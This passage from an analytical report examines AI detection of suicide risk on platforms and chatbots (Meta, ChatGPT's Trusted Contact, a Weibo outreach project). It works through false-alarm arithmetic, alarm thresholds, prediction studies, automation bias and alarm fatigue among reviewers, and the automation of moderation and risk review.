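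The planned emergency referrals go further because they will cover adults as well as teenagers and may send first responders to someone who has said nothing in public. Meta presents them as an extension of its work on posts, where staff make the decision.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that leaves more to the user. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to assess the case within an hour. If they also find a serious risk, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, without quotations from the chat. Either person can end the arrangement at any time. Parents with a linked teenage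 account could already receive similar notices.

The user therefore gets a warning and a chance to speak first, unlike someone who posts on Facebook or a teenager who runs a search. But the feature does nothing for people who never signed up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) describes a producer who opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature also did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the company should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

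OpenAI would need a much larger team if the feature covered everyone. It estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is 1.35 million people. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each person, the work would take 112,500 hours a week, which would require about 2,800 full-time reviewers.

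### A direct message on Weibo

In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe a Chinese project in which researchers chose to write only to the person at risk. They worked on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, where a user known as Zoufan had posted a note before her suicide in 2012. Strangers kept coming back to the note to write about their own despair, and by July 2018 it had over 1.3 million comments.

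Facebook's labels were a by-product of its reviewers' daily work. For Weibo, five psychology postgraduates who knew how to analyse suicidal writing read 27,007 comments from April 2017 and marked 2,786 of them, about 10 percent, as suicidal. The negative examples were 10,000 comments chosen at random from the rest. Both sets came from the same page, beneath a suicide note, so the model had to tell suicidal comments apart from others posted there. It used chunks of text, a suicide-related vocabulary compiled by experts, and estimates of each writer's personality and level of depression, but not replies from friends.

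Over the following year, the model flagged 24,727 of 387,823 new comments. The team sent a direct message for each flagged comment, contacting 12,486 people. The message expressed sympathy, listed hospitals and hotlines, linked to questionnaires about depression and suicidal thoughts, and offered a private conversation with a counsellor. Nobody called the police or told a relative. Because a false alarm led only to an unwanted message, the team could write to everyone the model flagged.

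About 44 percent of the recipients (5,542 people) responded. Of these, 4,318 completed the questionnaires and 2,321 wrote back, including 1,097 who did both. Twelve counsellors answered them and tried to persuade them to seek professional help. The counsellors were 23 years old on average, had three hours of training for the project, and received monthly supervision from psychiatrists and senior counsellors. Two-thirds of those who gave valid answers to the questionnaires had never had any psychological treatment, so the messages reached people whom ordinary services had missed.

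The postgraduates had graded the training comments from 0 to 3 and gave 134 the top grade, which meant that the writer needed emergency aid. But Liu and colleagues trained the model to output only yes or no. Someone about to attempt suicide therefore got the same message as someone who had vaguely wished to die, and both heard from a counsellor only if they wrote back first.

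## Setting the alarm threshold and judging whether detection helps

A false alarm on Weibo led only to an unwanted message, but one on Facebook can lead to police visiting someone's home. An operator that might send police needs to know what share of its alarms are false, because even a very good detector can be wrong nearly every time it raises one.

### Mostly false alarms from a good detector

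Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of genuine cases that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. Neither tells a reviewer how likely it is that the alarm on her screen is right. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct. It also depends on the base rate $b$, which is how common genuine cases are:

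$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times b}{\text{sensitivity} \times b + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - b)}$$

Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million posts show real risk, a base rate of 0.01 percent, and that a detector has 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. It flags 900 of the 1,000 and misses 100. It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,999,000 posts, which makes 99,990 false alarms. Only 900 of its 100,890 alarms, or 0.9 percent, are correct.

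At two minutes per alarm, review takes about 3,360 hours, a week's work for 84 people. If the reviewers keep 80 percent of the true alarms and 5 percent of the false ones, they pass on 720 real cases and about 5,000 false ones. Real cases then make up 12.6 percent of the list, 14 times the share before review, but the reviewers also discard 180 real cases, more than the software missed.

Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, does not show the problem. This detector is 99 percent accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99 percent accurate.

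### Where to put the threshold

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the software flags a post, but the software will then miss more real cases. The table shows the results for the same 10 million posts at three thresholds. The sensitivities and specificities are invented, and the reviewers' error rates are the same at all three thresholds.

| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
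|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| **Specificity** | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| **Alarms** | 100,890 | 10,699 | 1,400 |
| **PPV before review** | 0.9% | 6.5% | 28.6% |
| **Hours of review** | 3,360 | 357 | 47 |
| **Real cases missed by the software** | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| **Real cases lost at review** | 180 | 140 | 80 |
| **Real cases passed on** | 720 | 560 | 320 |
| **False cases passed on** | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
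| **PPV after review** | 12.6% | 52.8% | 86.5% |

The high-threshold column probably makes detection look better than it is. The false alarms that pass a high threshold look the most like real cases, so reviewers would wrongly keep more than 5 percent of them.

The right threshold depends on what happens to the people whose cases reviewers pass on. If a justified response does an amount of good $B$ and a needless one does an amount of harm $C$, responding to a case with probability $p$ of being real does more good than harm when

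$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

Suppose the operator judges that a needless police visit does a tenth as much harm as a justified visit does good. Visits then break even when 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent, are justified. The operator should choose the middle threshold over the low one, even though 12.6 percent of all visits at the low threshold would be justified. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds only 160 real cases and about 4,500 false ones, so just 3.4 percent of the extra visits would be justified.

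A private message sent to the wrong person does far less harm than a mistaken call to the police. If the harm is a thousandth of the benefit, the break-even point is about 0.1 percent, and the low threshold is easily good enough. An operator can set one threshold for messages and a much higher one for calls to the police. Meta's instruction to alert a parent when reviewers can't tell what a teenager meant is in effect a low threshold at the review stage, which makes sense only if a mistaken alert does little harm in most families.

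### Why test scores look better than real use

Researchers often test detectors on collections in which suicidal posts are far more common than on a real platform. If half of 1,000 test posts were suicidal, the detector in the example would raise 455 alarms, and 450 of them would be correct. The same detector would have a PPV of 98.9 percent on the test collection and 0.9 percent on the platform.

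An early study of Twitter shows the effect on a smaller scale. *Validating Machine Learning Algorithms for Twitter Data Against Established Measures of Suicidality* (Braithwaite, Giraud-Carrier and colleagues, 2016) tested a program on 135 users, 17 of whom counted as suicidal by their answers to a questionnaire. The program flagged 12 people and was right about nine, a PPV of 75 percent. If 1 percent of users were suicidal instead of 13 percent, the same error rates would give a PPV of about 17 percent. The program's overall accuracy was 92 percent, but classifying every user as not suicidal would have been 87 percent accurate.

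Newer test sets can be even less like a real feed. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026) describes a competition that used 1,635 Reddit posts from 153 people. About 63 percent of the posts expressed suicidal thoughts or something more serious. An operator can learn little from a high score on such a set about how many false alarms to expect in a feed where most posts are about everyday things.

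The labels are another weakness, because readers usually supply them and don't always agree. When two people trained in a standard clinical scale labelled the same 100 posts from a Dutch youth forum, their agreement was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then settled all their differences by discussion, which makes the labels consistent but not necessarily correct. Parsapoor, Koudys and Ruocco (2023), in *Suicide risk detection using artificial intelligence*, point out that most text collections come from users who weren't recruited for known suicidal thoughts or attempts.

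It is better to ask the people who wrote the posts. The Weibo project did this afterward, and 90 percent of the 1,403 people who gave valid answers reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. About half had at least a vague plan for suicide, and 39 percent had attempted it before. This suggests the model often flagged the right people, but the 1,403 were only 11 percent of those the team had contacted, and people who had been joking had little reason to fill in a questionnaire about depression.

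### Telling distress from an emergency

Even when an alarm is correct, the operator may not know which response the person needs. Someone who wishes they didn't exist may need a conversation and a plan for staying safe, while someone who has written a suicide note needs help at once. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested whether software can make this distinction. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels: a mention of suicide without personal risk; passive thoughts or serious distress; active thoughts with signs such as access to means; and a past or imminent attempt.

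The researchers compared his ratings with the output of OpenAI's moderation tool, which gives scores for self-harm content but not for clinical severity. They converted those scores into the four levels using cut-off points that they had set by hand. To measure the results they used F1, which combines PPV and recall into a single score between 0 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{PPV} \times \text{recall}}{\text{PPV} + \text{recall}}$$

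The tool had an F1 score of 0.86 for separating the two more serious levels from the other two, but 65 percent of the posts belonged to the serious levels, so a program that called every post serious would have scored 0.79. When Krishnan and colleagues averaged F1 over all four levels, the tool scored 0.40, compared with 0.24 for random guessing. It exaggerated the danger, assigning the top level to 69 of the 123 posts that the psychiatrist had put one level lower and to 21 of the 54 that expressed passive thoughts or distress.

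General-purpose language models did better when given the psychiatrist's definitions of the levels. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 0.56 and chose the exact level 59 percent of the time. It cost $1.05 per 1,000 posts, so grading all 100,890 alarms in the earlier example would cost about $106. An operator could use the grades to decide which alarms reviewers see first.

The experiment doesn't show that this would work on a general platform. All the posts came from a forum about suicide, so it didn't test whether the models could recognise, for example, a joke about homework. The same psychiatrist also wrote the definitions, the models' instructions and all 516 labels, which favours models that follow his instructions. Two colleagues rated 20 of the posts and never differed from him by more than one level, but 20 posts are too few to show whether other clinicians would generally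 agree with his labels. Krishnan and colleagues stress that comparing models with these labels measures agreement with a clinician's reading and cannot show what happened to any of the writers.

### People who have not said anything

A detector's sensitivity applies only to people who write something it could recognise. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 46.3 percent of people with suicidal thoughts disclose them. Even if all of them did so in posts, a detector with 90 percent sensitivity would find only 42 percent of people with suicidal thoughts, and the review in the example would reduce that to 33 percent.

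Shimgekar and colleagues tried to identify people before they disclosed suicidal thoughts. They studied 500 Reddit users who had posted on the suicide forum and 500 who had never taken part in any mental health forum. For the first group, they gave their model what each user had written before first posting there, along with replies and posts by people close to the user in the network. Two psychologists checked 150 of these histories and found nothing explicitly suicidal in 87 percent.

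The best model classified 95.5 percent of users correctly, but half of the users in the test were genuine cases. If it were equally accurate for both groups and one user in 1,000 was about to post on the suicide forum, about 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. The comparison group also made the task easier, because the model didn't have to distinguish suicidal people from people who were depressed but not suicidal. The warning would often be short, since users on average posted on the suicide forum within a day and a half of their last post elsewhere.

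*Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) tested its model more realistically, on the Dutch youth forum's actual mix of users, fewer than 4 percent of whom went on to write a suicidal post. The model caught 71 percent of these users, and 10 percent of its alarms were right, which implies that it also flagged about a quarter of everyone else. That many false alarms might be acceptable for offering extra support on a forum where teenagers already come for help, but hardly for alerting their parents.

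Neither study covers people at risk who never disclose it, because both count someone as at risk only if they later post about suicide. If the model flags someone who never posts about it, the researchers record a false alarm.

### Predictions from health records

Hospitals can check predictions against what happened, because their records show who later came in after self-harm, and death registers show who died. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of such predictions, covering 35 million records. The studies used patient files, insurance claims and registries, not social media posts.

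The review summarises each kind of prediction by its positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds that a case is real:

$$LR^+ = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}$$

The detector in the invented example has a ratio of 0.90/0.01, or 90. The pooled ratios for health records ranged from 6.5 to 9.9. Spittal and colleagues calculated what a ratio of 10 would mean for different groups of people over a year.

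| Group and outcome | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| **General population, suicide** | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| **People discharged from a psychiatric hospital, suicide** | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| **People discharged after treatment for self-harm, suicide** | 2% | 16.9% |
| **People discharged after treatment for self-harm, further self-harm** | 16% | 65.6% |

In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models missed 55 percent of those who died by suicide. Studies that compared selected cases with selected controls made prediction look easier, reporting a sensitivity of 82 percent for self-harm, against 46 percent in studies of whole groups. Spittal and colleagues rated only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias. They conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than older questionnaires. Hospitals should instead assess the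 needs of every patient who has harmed themselves and offer them suitable care.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. Of the 167 models they reviewed, researchers had tested only 14 on patients other than those used to build them, and five of these performed well. The two reviews judge models partly by different measures. Seyedsalehi's team looked at whether a model ranks people who later harm themselves above those who don't, which a model can do well even if most of its alarms are false. In practice, the reviews disagree about what to do when a hospital can't offer good aftercare to everyone. Its staff will decide who is most at risk by some method, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues report the argument that a tested model could make their judgement more consistent.

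These results don't apply directly to detectors that read posts. Health-record models try to forecast an event months away, whereas a post saying goodbye is evidence about the writer's state at that moment, so a detector of such posts could well have a higher likelihood ratio. But researchers have checked the health-record models against later hospital visits and deaths, while the studies of posts described here used a reader's opinion, a questionnaire or another post as the check.

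### Whether the response helps anyone

Detection is useful only if the response leaves people better off. Meta's published counts end with the referral, so they don't show how many people went to hospital willingly or under compulsion, or how many later harmed themselves. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (Marks, 2019), a law journal article, concluded that little was known about the safety or effectiveness of platforms' suicide predictions. According to *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*, it is also unknown how software that monitors people who contact crisis services affects involuntary treatment, police involvement and people's willingness to ask for help.

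The Weibo project tried to measure what happened after it sent its messages. Liu and colleagues compared the public posts of 2,031 people from the month before and the month after they talked to a counsellor. Words about death fell from 0.37 to 0.31 percent of all words. Words about the future rose by a statistically significant amount that was too small to show at two decimal places. The team had planned to repeat the depression questionnaire after a month, but too few people responded.

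The study had no comparison group, and the team contacted people just after they had written something desperate. Many would probably have written less about death a month later without any message, since people tend to move back towards their usual state after an extreme one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and recommend a randomised trial. The evidence on acceptability is also weak. Only 968 people, 8 percent of those contacted, gave valid answers, and 69 percent of them found the unrequested help acceptable.

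A randomised trial would have to be large. Suppose a message reduced the share of flagged users who need hospital treatment for self-harm within a year from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Researchers would need about 10,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The Weibo team reached 12,486 people in a year from the comments on a single post, so a large platform could recruit enough.

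Because it would be wrong to withhold help at random from people in obvious danger, a trial could compare two kinds of help, such as a standard message and a personal one from a counsellor. If the software sends messages automatically above a certain score, researchers could also compare people just above the threshold with people just below it, who should be alike in other respects. Either design needs follow-up through questionnaires or health records, which people would have to agree to.

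### The case for acting anyway

Supporters can reply that waiting for such evidence also has drawbacks. A detector works at any hour and can put the most urgent cases first. It can also reach people doctors never see. Blum and colleagues cite research showing that more than two-thirds of people who die by suicide had no contact with mental health professionals in the year before.

A rescue can show that detection helped, even without a trial, as when police find someone unconscious after an overdose and an ambulance arrives in time. But a list of rescues doesn't show how many visits were needless or harmful, or how often a friend would have called for help a few minutes later.

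Marks argued that scoring people's suicide risk and calling the police, which can lead to a compulsory psychiatric evaluation, amounts to practising medicine. *Health Law Scholar Contends Facebook's Suicide Risk Scoring Software Constitutes Practice* summarises the New York Times report of 31 December 2018 that publicised this argument. Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, called the demand to regulate Facebook's system like medicine "misguided and alarmist". Whether the comparison with medicine holds depends largely on how the system responds. A prompt to ring a friend is close to what any worried acquaintance might suggest, but few acquaintances can start a process that ends in confinement in a psychiatric ward.

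### What can go wrong

The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019) warns that a call to the police can lead to a warrantless home search or a violent confrontation. Marks adds unnecessary confinement, stigma, and the possibility that the intervention itself increases the risk of suicide. A frightening visit could do that, for example, by convincing someone that it is dangerous to tell anyone how he feels. These concerns show why setting $C$ near zero in the threshold formula would be a mistake, but they aren't measured rates, so they can't supply its value.

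Detection reduces the privacy even of people who never trigger an alarm, because the software has to score their posts too. Marks pointed out in 2018 and 2019 that US health privacy law did not cover these scores, because Facebook is not a healthcare provider. He feared that companies could pass the scores to advertisers or data brokers, but that risk is not evidence that Facebook did so.

People may also stop writing about their feelings if they think the police might read their posts. Suppose a tenth of the people at real risk stop. With the middle threshold, the number of real cases passed on drops from 560 to 504, and the share of passed-on cases that are justified barely changes. The operator sees slightly fewer alarms and can't tell whether fewer people are in danger or fewer are willing to say so. The people who stop writing also lose replies from friends who might have helped.

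The British charity Samaritans ran into this problem in October 2014 with Samaritans Radar, an app for Twitter. Anyone could sign up, and the app scanned the tweets of the accounts they followed and e-mailed them when it found phrases that suggested distress. The people whose tweets it scanned had not agreed to this and were not told when it sent an alert about them. Critics, including people with mental illness who used Twitter for mutual support, objected that a bully or stalker could use the app to learn when a target was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended it in early November, less than two weeks after launch.

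Users objected to a charity deciding who should hear about their distress, even though the tweets were public and no police were involved. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact avoids much of this problem because the user chooses who is told.

Marks, in *Medical Versus Social AI Based Suicide Prediction*, recommends that platforms let users opt in or out and respond to predictions only with "soft touch" interventions. Platforms can tolerate many false alarms if their response is mild. Using only soft touch interventions is harder to defend when someone is describing an overdose on live video, because a message with a helpline number would probably come too late.

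Marks also recommends training first responders to handle mental health emergencies safely. Such training would help whether or not the alarm was right, and it would lower the alarm threshold. If it halved the harm of a needless visit, the break-even point in the earlier example would fall from 9.1 to 4.8 percent.

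## Deciding where people can step in

Better training for first responders limits the harm of a mistaken alarm after it has gone out. An operator can also put people at points where they can prevent the mistake or notice it sooner.

| Where a person steps in | What it catches | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approving the objective** | A goal that rewards the wrong behaviour | Little staff time, possibly some viewing or sales | Approvers look only at the number that the objective raises |
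| **Approving a model change** | Faults that show up before launch | A delay to each release | The check becomes a form to fill in, and slow harms appear later |
| **Reviewing single cases** | False alarms | Minutes per case | Missed cases never reach the reviewer, who may also agree too readily or stop paying attention |
| **Sampling decisions afterwards** | Error rates and patterns | A fixed amount of review time | The sample contains too few rare errors, and the harm has already happened |
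| **Stopping the system** | Harm in progress | Everything useful that the system was doing | Nobody notices in time or has the authority to act |
| **Adjusting one's own feed** | A poor match that only the user can recognise | The user's time | Few people do it, or it has little effect |

### Which decisions people can check one by one

If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of Meta's 19,000 emergency referrals a year, the total would be 9,500 hours, the work of five or six people. Reviewers also have to read the false alarms, which can multiply the work many times over, but a large company can afford that.

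It would be impractical for people to review every ranking before users see it. If a billion people each opened a feed ten times a day, checking each page for one second would take 2.8 million hours a day, or about 350,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Users would also have to wait for pages that now arrive in a fraction of a second.

Even unlimited staff couldn't judge most rankings one at a time, because a single ranking usually has no right answer. A reviewer can read a post and judge whether the writer seems to be in danger, but she can't tell from one page of a feed whether a sad video was a bad choice for a teenager, because the harm may come from seeing fifty of them in a row. For feeds, it makes more sense to approve the ranking system's objective beforehand and to inspect several weeks of a user's feed afterwards.

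People can approve an objective quickly, and one decision about how much weight to give replies affects every page. But they need a measure that the recommender isn't trained to raise, such as survey answers, because session length alone doesn't distinguish a worthwhile feed from one that is hard to put down.

### Automated approval of changes at Meta

Until 2025, people at Meta did almost all the reviews that check whether a new feature might expose private data, harm children or spread toxic content, and a feature could not reach users until they approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews. The team building a feature would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" that listed the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team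 would then confirm that it had met those requirements. A person would review the project only if it involved new risks or the team wanted more feedback.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report in an interview summarised in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, saying "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that software applies rules people have written in advance, for example on deleting data, and that a person handles anything the rules don't cover.

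These accounts differ less than they seem to, because in Sherman's version people approve the rule and software applies it to each project. This works well for data deletion, where one rule can fit thousands of products, but badly when a team doesn't recognise a risk and so leaves it out of its answers. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises. Meta also judges product teams partly on how fast they launch.

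The automation has since gone further. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief privacy officer for products, describes a company-wide programme that carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. Software fills in forms, scans proposals and code for problems, and suggests remedies for experts to consider. Protti wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default". He writes that the programme finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently. Meta could test this by having experts review a random sample of projects without seeing the software's findings, and publishing how many risks the software missed.

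### When reviewers agree too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. It could lead a reviewer to report a harmless post to the police because the software gave it a high score. Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

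In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82 percent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77 percent of the figures taken from the wrong place in a table, but only 31 percent of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules of the task. That is a bad sign for moderation, where the difficult cases also depend on applying a rule in context.

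Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for the others. A bonus for the best performers made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it.

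Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards these results were wrong. Someone who reviews suggestions from a system that is nearly always right has less reason to keep checking, and may well miss more of its errors.

Automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while experts doing familiar work showed much weaker bias or none. This gives some reason to expect less automation bias from trained suicide reviewers than from Beck's participants.

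Reviewers can also reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), US military cadets and members of the public made an identification and then received advice from an AI system. They switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 9.0 percent of cases in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other. In both samples, they were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook things that a system fails to flag, which is the other form of automation bias.

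Whether review improves decisions depends on both kinds of mistake. If the software is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and reviewers correct a share $c$ of its errors but overturn a share $o$ of its correct decisions, review reduces the number of errors only when

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,o$$

Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of the software's errors. If the software is wrong 5 percent of the time, reviewers must overturn fewer than 3.2 percent of its correct decisions for review to reduce the total number of errors. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, the limit falls to 0.6 percent. Reviewers who reduced errors in an early version can therefore add errors to a more accurate one. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. An operator whose system might send police to someone's home could reasonably accept many more errors of one kind than of the other.

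An operator can estimate $c$ and $o$ by slipping cases with known answers into the queue. It can also ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the software's score.

### When reviewers see too many alarms

People who receive too many alarms, especially uninformative ones, tend to respond to fewer of them. Hospitals have studied this problem, called alarm fatigue, for years because their software warns staff about drug interactions and overdue tests.

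*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted about 19 percent of reminders about recommended care and almost none of the drug warnings. For each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting one was 30 percent lower. At that rate, a clinician who would accept 20 percent of reminders at one per visit would accept about 7 percent at four per visit.

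Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that a clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The number of visits made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that cluttering each case with reminders does more harm than the number of cases or how long a reminder has been in use.

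Ancker and colleagues observed clinicians at work rather than assigning reminders at random, so other differences among the clinicians or their patients may explain part of the pattern. A clinician who ignores a reminder may also be right to do so. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a similar result from British hospitals, where nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than ten. The British study was also observational and relied partly on the nurses' own reports.

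If the pattern carries over to suicide detection, an operator should group each person's flagged posts into a single case instead of sending them to reviewers one by one. The earlier detector with a low threshold is a harder problem because only one in 112 of its alarms was real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

### Moderation with fewer reviewers

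Platforms increasingly make most moderation decisions without a human reviewer. When large platforms restrict content, EU law requires them to report the decision to a public database and state whether they used automation. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million of these self-reported entries, from the database's first 100 days, with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. The database also leaves out posts that a platform decided not to restrict, so the automated share of its entries can't show how much harmful content the software missed. A platform that deletes spam in bulk will look highly automated even if people handle all its difficult cases.

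Meta has already handed about half of its human review requests to language models. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, suggests a much larger cut to come. But 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the Financial Times, says only that human review may fall by over 90 percent for some types of content. It adds that people usually handle users' appeals. In March, Meta said that people would keep the complex cases, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026).

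Meta employees later told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that they complained that the software misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly removes posts, and that some remaining teams have lost half their staff. Meta answered that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when acting on violations and found 10 percent more violations.

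Both sides could be right, because Meta's figure is an average. Suppose human reviewers get 10 percent of decisions wrong in every language, while the software gets 8 percent wrong in the languages that make up nine-tenths of posts and 15 percent wrong in the rest. The software's overall error rate would be 8.7 percent, 13 percent lower than the reviewers' rate, but users of the smaller languages would be considerably worse off. Meta would have to publish error rates by language to settle this.

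Software can also assist moderators without replacing them. In *Power Echoes* (2026), 50 people judged online conflicts between a stronger and a weaker party, some of them with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. The suggestions reduced or removed five of the moderators' biases, but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had prepared high-quality suggestions using judgements from real moderators, so an actual AI system might do worse.

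### Whether oversight adds risks of its own

In the short position paper *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) argue that people who oversee recommenders can cause new failures. The paper is about cascades, in which several small faults combine into a serious one. People often check the data that a recommender learns from, so their mistakes can enter the next model, which then makes worse recommendations and collects worse data. Kennedy and colleagues also argue that overseers may put their employer's goals ahead of responsible design.

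The paper's main evidence is an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some participants worked alone, some with an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with one that favoured men and Germans. Participants chose the applicant the AI preferred only about 55 percent of the time, even when it gave that applicant a clearly better grade. Kennedy and colleagues describe the experiment as finding that people gave correct oversight only about half the time, but the 55 percent figure measures how often people followed the advice, not how often they were right.

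The experiment still gives reason for concern about oversight. Participants followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one. On their own they had somewhat favoured women, but with the biased AI they discriminated against women and Italians. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. That supports the point about employers' goals, although hiring and lending are very different from recommending videos.

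Another of the paper's examples is weaker. The paper cites a finding that Meta detected possible violations far more often in Arabic than in Hebrew because it had a classifier for hostile speech only in Arabic. The fault was a decision about which software to build, and more human review of Hebrew posts might have reduced the imbalance.

The argument about cascades is stronger than the evidence offered for it. In the earlier example with the middle threshold, reviewers wrongly discarded 140 of the 700 real cases the software had found. Facebook used posts that reviewers had cleared as examples of harmless posts when it trained its detector. An operator that did the same here would train its next detector to treat posts from 140 people in danger as harmless. The detector would then flag fewer posts like theirs, and reviewers would have fewer chances to notice the mistake. A second reviewer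 could check a sample of the cleared posts before they enter the training data.

People can also do harm by stepping in directly. For example, staff at the Chinese video platform pushed bedtime reminders up the ranking, and the reminders increased night use. Neither example justifies removing people altogether, because a system without reviewers would keep the errors they now catch. Kennedy and colleagues themselves ask designers to think harder about what they expect people to do.

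### Sampling decisions and stopping the system

An operator that can't review every decision can check a random sample afterwards. If reviewers inspect $n$ decisions and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$. For a sample of 3,000, that limit is about 0.1 percent, which would still allow about 10 million errors a day in a system that handles 10 billion pages a day.

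Random samples are especially poor at finding missed suicidal posts. The low-threshold detector missed 100 real cases among nearly 9.9 million posts it did not flag, so a random sample of 10,000 of those would probably contain none. Sampling heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold works better, as does tracing any case that a friend reported. Neither method will find people whose posts score very low and seem ordinary to their friends.

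An operator who has prepared can stop a system quickly, but needs something to put in its place. A shop can show bestsellers. A social platform can show posts in chronological order, although in the 2020 experiment on Facebook this raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources. Turning off a suicide detector ends its false alarms but also the help it brings. Before launch, the operator should decide what would trigger a stop, who can order it and what will run instead. A harm that builds up over months may never trigger a stop, so someone should also review measures that change slowly on fixed dates.

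### Users as overseers

Users know things about their feeds that no employee does, such as whether an evening of videos was worth the time. They also outnumber any review team. But a user who taps "not interested" adds one event to a log that may hold thousands of her video views, and the platform decides how much the tap counts.

In 2022, Mozilla tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers who installed its browser extension. It measured how often YouTube still recommended videos similar to ones they had rejected. Compared with doing nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 percent, "Dislike" 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent. YouTube objected that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics, since that could create echo chambers. That is a fair point about topics, but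 a user who taps "Not interested" may reasonably expect more than an 11 percent reduction.

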